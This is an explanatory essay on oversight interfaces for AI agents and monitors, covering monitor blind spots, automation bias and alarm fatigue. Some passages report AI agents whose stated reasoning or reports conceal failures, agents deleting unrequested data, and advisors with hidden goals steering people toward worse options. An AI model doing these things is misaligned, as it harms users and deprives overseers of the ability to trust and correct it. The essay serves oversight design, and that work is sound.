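# Designing oversight interfaces that show when their own signals are unreliable

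## What oversight interfaces show and how their signals go wrong

An oversight interface is the set of screens, alarms and controls through which a person watches an AI system and intervenes in what it does. Hospitals need one for software that reads brain scans, and companies need one for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The operator, who reads the interface and decides whether to act, usually sees the system's behaviour only through signals such as a risk score, an alarm, a trace of the agent's steps or a status light. Any of these signals can be noisy, out of date or broken, and a good interface would let the operator notice when that has happened. Research on alarms, instruments and the display of uncertainty, along with recent studies of AI, can help address how to build such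 an interface and whether operators then make better decisions.

### From the AI system to the operator's action

An oversight interface usually gets its signals from a monitor, an automatic checker that judges the AI system's behaviour. The monitor may be a classifier, a second language model or a fixed rule. The AI system produces a record of its behaviour, the monitor judges part of that record, and the interface turns the judgement into a signal. The operator reads the signal, forms a belief about the case, and then lets the agent continue, blocks a command or shuts the agent down. Each step loses some information, which the operator can recover only by going back to the original record.

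Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a language model checks the agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because a persuasive one could sway the monitor, and the tool output because it can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. The monitor's fast first stage also outputs only yes or no, so a command that barely passed gets the same result as one that was plainly safe. After the monitor blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and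 asks the user to decide.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews both their reasoning and their tool use within 30 minutes of a session's end. It assigns a category and a severity, and alerts human reviewers. If an agent has deleted a file, the reviewers can repair the damage and prevent a repetition, but they are too late to stop the deletion.

The stage at which operators review an agent's work also limits what they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a person who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. Even when the interface shows complete and accurate information, people may still approve a dangerous action. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent, and at one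 point in each session a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no codebase of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify a product change, so the exact figure may not carry over to other settings. Users also don't approve everything by reflex. In ordinary use they accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

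The last step, from decision to effect, can also fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work on agents, and that some agent actions may be impossible to undo.

### A worked example and a rule for review

Suppose a company's coding agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful (for example, deleting data that nobody asked them to delete). The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.1%. A monitor checks every action. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 90%, so it flags nine of the ten and misses one. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is 5%, so it also raises about 500 false alarms a day.

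Measured rates for real monitors fall both above and below these figures. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a sensitivity of about 93% for the fast first stage of its monitor. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, and the two together have a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a sensitivity of 83%. The monitor in the example is close to the first stage alone. The example's base rate is an assumption.

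Operators cannot review 10,000 actions, so they need a rule for choosing. Let a review cost c and a missed harm cost L. A review costs c whether or not the case turns out to be harmful. Skipping it costs nothing if the case is harmless and L if it is harmful, so at a probability of harm p the expected cost of skipping is pL. Review is the cheaper choice when c < pL, which is to say when

p > c/L.

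With c = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%. An unflagged action has about a 0.01% probability of harm (one harmful action among some 9,500 unflagged ones), which is far below the threshold. A flagged action has a probability of just under 2%, which is slightly above it.

The rule assumes that a review always finds the harm in time. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the harmful cases they see, a review saves prL on average and the threshold rises to c/(rL). If r were the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, the threshold would be about 7.4%, and reviewing the example's alarms would cost more than it saved. The testers had no alarm to warn them, so operators who respond to a flag may do much better. At these costs, the alarms are worth reviewing only if operators recognise at least about 57% of the flagged harms.

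### Noise, drift and indicator failure

The most common fault in a signal is noise. The monitor works as it did in testing and makes errors at known rates, but the operator doesn't know whether a particular alarm is one of them. An interface can show this uncertainty by displaying the system's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own judgement being right. Displayed confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often judgements made with that confidence are right.

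Drift is a change over time in the cases or the AI system that makes the monitor's measured accuracy out of date. Anthropic measured its 0.4% false-positive rate on 10,000 commands from its own employees' sessions. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for paying subscribers, whose projects and habits may differ. The rate may not have changed, but the original measurement can't show whether it did. In the worked example, if the false-positive rate had gradually risen from 5% to 10%, an alarm would look the same as before, but the probability that it indicated harm would be only 0.9%, and the rule would no longer call for a review.

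An operator who takes cases one at a time is unlikely to notice such a change. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that some signals emerge only in aggregate, so they separate real-time oversight from slower, systemic oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects single scans, while clinical safety officers watch for drift across many.

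Indicator failure occurs when a signal no longer tracks its target at all. For example, a crashed monitor may leave an empty list of alarms, which looks the same as a day without problems. The failure can be harder to notice with AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite findings that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An operator who relies on this reasoning or plan may be reading fluent text that has little connection to the agent's behaviour. The monitor's accuracy figures don't help in these cases, because they describe how it performs when its inputs are informative.

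Each fault needs a different response. If the signal is noisy, the operator can examine the case more closely. Drift requires a new measurement on recent cases, which is normally someone else's job. If the indicator has failed, the operator should ignore the signal and find another source. If the interface labelled all three faults "low confidence", the operator would have to guess which response was needed.

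### The thermometer that may be broken

A greenhouse thermometer reads 20 degrees, and its maker says it is accurate to within half a degree. That margin expresses ordinary uncertainty about the temperature. But if the thermometer is stuck, the greenhouse could be at any temperature and the margin no longer applies. Not knowing whether it is stuck is an example of second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a signal, or the confidence attached to it, can be trusted.

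Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, similarly distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. Their example is a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The chance of heads is one half, unless a trickster supplied a two-headed coin. They doubt that anyone can readily quantify the possibility of such a trick.

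Theorists have long disputed whether probabilities of probabilities make sense. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) uses the notation P[P(rain) = 0.3] = 0.7 for a forecaster's 70% confidence that the chance of rain is 30%. We can observe whether it rains, but we can't directly observe whether the chance of rain was 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised this difficulty in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, originally from 1987). He asked whether the mind would need one thermometer for the certainty of propositions and another for the reliability of thermometers, then expressed second-order statements in ordinary probability theory. That approach works well for instruments, because whether a thermometer is stuck is a fact that someone can check.

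Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 10% chance that the thermometer is stuck. If the thermometer works, there is no chance of frost. If it is stuck, the gardener has only the season to go by, which suggests a 30% chance of frost. The overall probability of frost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The gardener needs only that number to decide whether to light the heater. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out more generally that even models with second-order beliefs typically average them into a single probability when making a decision.

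An interface needs to show more than the average, because the gardener could also fetch a second thermometer, and the average doesn't show how much that would help. The same holds for the coding agents. If the monitor has crashed and flags nothing, the probability that a silent case is harmful rises from 0.01% to the base rate of 0.1%. Both figures are below the 1% threshold, so even an operator who knew of the crash would have no reason to review any single silent case picked at random. Over a whole day, however, the crash loses a net gain of roughly 390, because a working monitor lets operators prevent nine harms, worth 900, for about 510 in review costs. A check on the monitor that costs as much as four reviews is worthwhile once the chance of a crash exceeds about 1%, provided that operators recognise the flagged harms and that the check leads to a repair before the day's actions begin.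 The operator can make that calculation only if the interface shows doubt about the monitor separately from doubt about the case.

### What effective oversight requires

An operator who knows that a signal is unreliable still needs the means to act on that knowledge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects; epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it; self-control, including the ability to stay attentive; and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that does not work gives only what they call a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge, so a noisy signal with known error rates can still provide it. If an indicator fails unnoticed, the operator loses that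 access but still believes they have it.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the operator searches for informative cues until the evidence warrants a step. The cues must be available, and the operator must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires a feasible action and a person with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. They list "valid confidence estimates" among the useful cues, and their template for documenting an oversight arrangement includes an entry for how the oversight tools themselves can fail, with delayed data as the example. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This tested whether the template was usable and revealed gaps in responsibility, but it did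 not measure whether oversight caught more errors afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for such measurements, covering detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills oversight needs, and that current agent interfaces make this worse. They therefore propose rotating staff and maintaining their skills, as well as improving displays.

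Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these requirements legal duties, but only for high-risk AI systems, so whether it applies to a given coding agent depends on how the agent is used. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

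Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to follow an automatic aid, or to trust its lack of alerts, without adequate checking. On this point it requires only that the system enable overseers "to remain aware of" a possible tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The wording also concerns the output of the high-risk system, and nothing in Article 14 expressly requires an interface to show whether a separate monitor is accurate, up to date or running. A regulator could try to read such a duty into the provisions on detecting malfunctions.

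Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the article's wording but set new dates for it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that come under EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

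## Why people follow a monitor that is wrong

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. This requires them to notice the tendency in themselves, but studies of pilots, control-room tasks and data analysis suggest that people often don't. They may not realise how little they checked, and may not mention the machine's influence when they later explain their decisions.

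### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation bias, in the broad sense used so far, covers two lapses. In the first, which researchers call complacency, an operator accepts the monitor's judgement without opening the record. In the second, which is automation bias in a narrower sense, the operator opens the record, sees that it contradicts the monitor and follows the monitor anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call these weak and strong automation bias, and regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference to the machine's supposed authority.

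Either lapse can lead to an error of omission, in which the operator fails to act because no alarm sounded, or an error of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong alarm or recommendation. For example, an operator would make an error of omission by letting an agent continue deleting customer records because the company's monitor missed it. The operator would make an error of commission by blocking a clean-up that the monitor flagged, although the log shows that the user requested it. Operators risk errors of omission through reliance, which means treating a silent alarm as an all-clear, and errors of commission through compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds.

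A missed harm doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that operators are complacent only if they check less often than would be optimal. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count it as complacency when an unreasonable workload leaves no time to check. In the worked example, silent cases fall far below the threshold for review, so an operator who never opens them follows the rule correctly and still misses one harm a day. The operator would be complacent if they failed to check whether the monitor still works.

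### Pilots and the wrong engine

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave some pilots in a simulated engine fire an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of these pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Since the scenario misled some pilots even without automated advice, the effect of the automation is closer to the 50-point difference than to 75%.

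A wrong aid can also leave people worse off than no aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) that tested pilots on in-flight icing. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than those without one, mainly because they followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it didn't fit.

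The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in a command-and-control task. These results suggest that an oversight interface should describe a problem and leave the choice of action to the operator, but Manzey and colleagues expected the same pattern in their first experiment and did not find it. Their aids ranged from one that only diagnosed a fault to one that also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed it, and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

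### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and bias to the way people divide their attention. In their model, an operator's readiness to leave an automatic system unchecked depends on the operator's attitudes and on the system's properties, including how reliable it has been. Circumstances then determine how far this readiness affects behaviour. Under a heavy workload, checking the system takes attention away from other tasks, so the operator checks less and has a less complete picture of the situation.

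As long as the system works, the incomplete picture does no harm. After each shift without trouble, the operator learns that checking was unnecessary and becomes more likely to skip it next time. An error with visible consequences makes the operator more likely to check, but a reliable system rarely produces one. Suppose an operator in the worked example spot-checks 100 silent cases a day. If one in about 9,500 silent cases is a missed harm, the operator will take about 95 days on average to find one, and will have opened thousands of harmless cases by then.

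Earlier experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) support the roles of workload and past reliability. Participants who had other tasks to do at the same time noticed fewer failures of an automatic system when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The difference disappeared when they only had to watch the system. But heavy workload can't be the whole cause. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart traces.

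Researchers also disagree about whether the operator is saving effort or trusting the machine too much. Linda Skitka and colleagues favoured the first explanation. In their 2000 study, a belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The same belief had strongly predicted these errors in their earlier work, where participants could easily see all the relevant information. They concluded that effort matters more when evidence is hard to reach. If so, an interface that puts the contrary evidence in plain view will prevent errors that come from saving effort, but some operators will see the evidence and still believe the machine.

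### Three routes to an error of commission

Manzey's group studied these causes with a simulator in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then comes on, and an automatic aid offers a diagnosis. The participant can accept it or first check the tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, so the clicks show what each person looked at before deciding. A reading stays visible for ten seconds, and two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, so checking a diagnosis takes time from that task.

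In two earlier studies with this task, the aid at some point gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% of participants accepted in one study and 75% in the other. Manzey and colleagues report that the people who made this error of commission had generally not opened the readings they needed to cross-check the diagnosis, and that only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error.

The second experiment in the 2012 paper pointed to two more reasons people follow a wrong aid. Some participants knew that a reading contradicted the aid but discounted the reading. Others looked at the correct reading without taking it in. Clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, because both groups opened the reading. For the same reason, a log showing that an operator opened an agent's trace doesn't prove that the operator understood it.

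A warning that a monitor is unreliable can also fail, because a complacent operator may never open the panel that contains it, and another may read it and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

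### What an experienced failure teaches

In the model, operators who have experienced a failure are less willing to leave a system unchecked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this by exposing some of 24 participants to failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency. The 21% who accepted the wrong diagnosis in this study were five people, too few to show whether the extra checking prevented many errors.

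Manzey and colleagues then tracked trust and checking over repeated use, and found that an aid's failures had a stronger effect than its reliable performance. This asymmetry is useful if operators have been checking too little, but it can also lead them to reject a good system. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it even when it outperformed human judgement. An operator who has just seen the monitor fail still doesn't know how often it fails.

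### Anthropic's trial on judgement calls

Much expert work has no instruments like those in the cockpit and the space capsule, which could show that the aid was wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of whether experts still make the important decisions themselves in such work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end its advisory programme for farms.

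*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that the analysis required. Analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme. They could weight farms equally or by production, and compare adjusted productivity levels between farms or changes in productivity over time. Both options were defensible in every case. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

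Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. This difference of 72 percentage points is the trial's main estimate of the agent's influence. If nobody reacted against the agent's advice, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

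Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, about 53 percentage points more than if it agreed.

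The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, and that effect may be due to chance (p = 0.069). Yet in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four earlier preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If a reviewer examines only the recommendation, the agent may therefore have had most of its influence before the review begins.

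Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They weren't necessarily hiding its influence, since someone persuaded by a good argument may simply give that argument as the reason. But an organisation that relies on such explanations to judge how much the AI influenced a decision will underestimate its influence.

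The trial measured deference rather than error, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view who accepts a reasonable suggestion has made no mistake. Working with the agent may have helped overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

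The agent in the trial followed an assigned preference, but an agent without one has preferences too. In a separate check with no assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several analysts consult the same model and follow it as closely as the participants did, their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion is sound.

*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI advisor. Advisors with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that participants would prefer it by a factor of roughly five to eight. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisors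 helpful. Because one option was worse, the study could measure error, and it shows harm more clearly than Anthropic's trial. However, the participants were making consumer and personal choices and had no professional duty to check the advice.

### Expertise, training and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a review that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Other evidence on expertise is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues (1998), however, found that more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram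 readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either. Ma and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, for which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science assessment. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the task. People who handed over more to the agent got further, but their answers were more likely to be invalid. An expert could find mistakes in that assessment, whereas the choices in Anthropic's trial had no wrong answer. Expertise may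 help people catch errors without making them more independent on matters of judgement.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. They also found that two-person crews were as prone to both as people working alone, so adding a second operator does not guarantee a second check.

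Accountability has helped in some experiments, but not all. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that participants made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study of professional pilots, making some of them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

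## False alarms and operators who stop responding

Operators can also trust a monitor too little. If nearly every alarm they open turns out to be false, they may respond late, respond to only some alarms or switch the alarms off. Researchers call this alarm fatigue, and true alarms that need no action can contribute to it. Even a monitor that did well in testing can cause it, because harmful cases are usually rare, so false alarms can outnumber true ones.

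### How often an alarm is right

The predictive value of a monitor is the share of its alarms that are correct. It depends on the monitor's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, but also on the base rate b, which the monitor's designers don't control. Harmful actions that the monitor flags make up a share sb of all actions, and harmless actions that it flags make up a share f(1 − b). Bayes' rule therefore gives

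predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

In the coding-agent example, the monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones a day, so its predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9/509, or 1.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would cut the false alarms to about 50 and raise the predictive value to about 15%. With the rates Anthropic measured, its two-stage monitor would reach about 17% at the same base rate. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since catching all ten harms at a 5% false-positive rate would raise the predictive value to only 2%.

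The share of harmful cases that raise an alarm is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that indicate harm. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) illustrates the difference with an airport scanner that gives the correct result for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are correct.

A low predictive value doesn't by itself justify ignoring alarms. In the worked example, the predictive value is 1.8%, which is still above the 1% threshold for review. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be correct for about 98% of them, but will forgo the net gain of 391 a day (harms worth 900, less 509 in review costs) from reviewing every alarm and recognising the harms.

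### The cry-wolf effect

People tend to respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so they answered roughly half the alarms if half were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

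Matching the response rate to the alarms' predictive value is a poor policy when the alarms look alike, because each one is then equally likely to be true and equally worth reviewing. In the worked example, an operator who did this would open about 9 of the 509 alarms and, choosing at random, would find a real harm about once every six days. The monitor would lose about 98% of its value even though its accuracy had not changed.

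People are much less likely to ignore alarms they can check. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, who did several tasks at once, including a quality check with an alarm system. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not verify an alarm, and most of those whose alarms were correct half the time or less ignored many of them. In the second, participants could compare each alarm with the underlying data, which took time away from another task, and they ignored far fewer. This improvement persisted in the third experiment, in which checking took more effort. In the fourth, an additional task led participants to ignore more alarms again.

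Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), reports that without the option to check, most participants in these experiments answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, so matching may be less common than Bliss and colleagues found. With the option, such extreme responses were rarer except at the lowest predictive values. Schuler also warns that averages over a whole session can mislead, because someone who answers every alarm at first and none later will seem to have used a mixed strategy throughout.

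An oversight interface should therefore link each alarm to the record of the action that triggered it, but the link will help less if the operator has too much other work. The experiments may also understate the problem for AI agents, since the lowest predictive value tested was 10%, several times higher than in the worked example.

### Effects on compliance and reliance

In 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms and misses affect operators differently. False alarms reduce compliance, because operators learn that an alarm may not indicate a real problem. Misses reduce reliance, and operators who no longer trust the absence of an alarm spend time checking cases that the monitor has not flagged.

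An experiment by Dixon and Wickens (2006), which Schuler describes, largely supported this. Participants flew simulated missions while an automatic aid helped them watch a set of gauges for failures. There were ten failures, and the experimenters added either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms mainly hurt participants' monitoring of the gauges, while misses hurt their other tasks.

In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, however, false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Participants whose aid gave many false alarms did worse at a simultaneous tracking task than those with no aid. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that when the share of correct alarms was 10 percentage points higher, participants were about 7 points more likely to comply without checking. When the share of correct silences was 10 points higher,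 they were about 9 points more likely to rely on the silence without checking. The two effects did not differ significantly.

False alarms are not always the worse error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to watch for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. According to Schuler, the pilots did better on both tasks with an alerting aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each.

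The designer of a monitor makes this trade-off by choosing how suspicious an action must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose a lower threshold in the worked example would catch the tenth harm and add 50 false alarms. If operators review every alarm, the daily net gain rises from 391 to 440. But if the extra false alarms cause them to skip some at random, the improvement disappears once they review fewer than about 89% of alarms. A designer who assumes operators will answer every alarm is therefore likely to set the threshold too low.

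### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals provide some of the best data on false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

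Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using heart traces and other measurements. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, which means a predictive value of about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a "false positive rate", but that term normally means the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The figure depends heavily on one unusual patient, who accounted for 45% of the judged alarms and whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in some of the electrodes.

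Accuracy also varied by alarm type. About 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that can kill within minutes, were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. A nurse who learned to discount all alarms equally would also discount the most accurate ones. An oversight interface that reports a single predictive value for all its alarms would hide such differences from the operator.

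Many true alarms needed no response. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes reached the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening.

Some of the excess alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's default alarm limit of 130. The patient also had a persistent irregular rhythm that repeatedly triggered its own alarm. These two alarms, together with others, went off an average of 211 times an hour over six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

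Warnings about the equipment added to the load. The monitors issued 791,632 technical alarms, about 79% of them text messages reporting either interference in the heart trace or the failure of a single electrode. If interference continues, the monitor stops detecting abnormal rhythms and sounds another alarm to report this. From then on, the nurse can't take silence to mean that the patient is safe, but the alarm that signals this arrives among hundreds of thousands of less important messages. Designers of oversight interfaces will face the same problem if their interfaces report every brief fault in a monitor.

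The San Francisco study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Drew and colleagues cite a patient's death in 2010 after staff failed to respond to repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The size of the effect is less certain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and little evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. Responding to alarms also takes time, which *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, puts at 35% of intensive care nurses' working hours.

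### When an aid is worse than none

Operators who respond badly to an inaccurate aid might do better without it. To estimate how reliable an aid must be to help, Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no significant difference, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of its judgements that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

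Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They excluded several studies that lacked a proper comparison and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They estimated a similar crossover, 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossover to estimate. They also found no reliable relationship between an aid's predictive value and its benefit, though with so few studies they could easily have missed one.

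The 70% figure is even less useful for rare harms, because reliability counts the harmless actions a monitor correctly leaves unflagged as well as its correct alarms. The monitor in the worked example classifies 95% of all actions correctly, but 98% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time but would prevent no harm. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and below the whole confidence interval if they counted none.

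For an AI agent, it is better to weigh the harms that operators actually catch against the effort of reviewing alarms and any loss in the operators' other work. This requires measuring how operators respond to alarms.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

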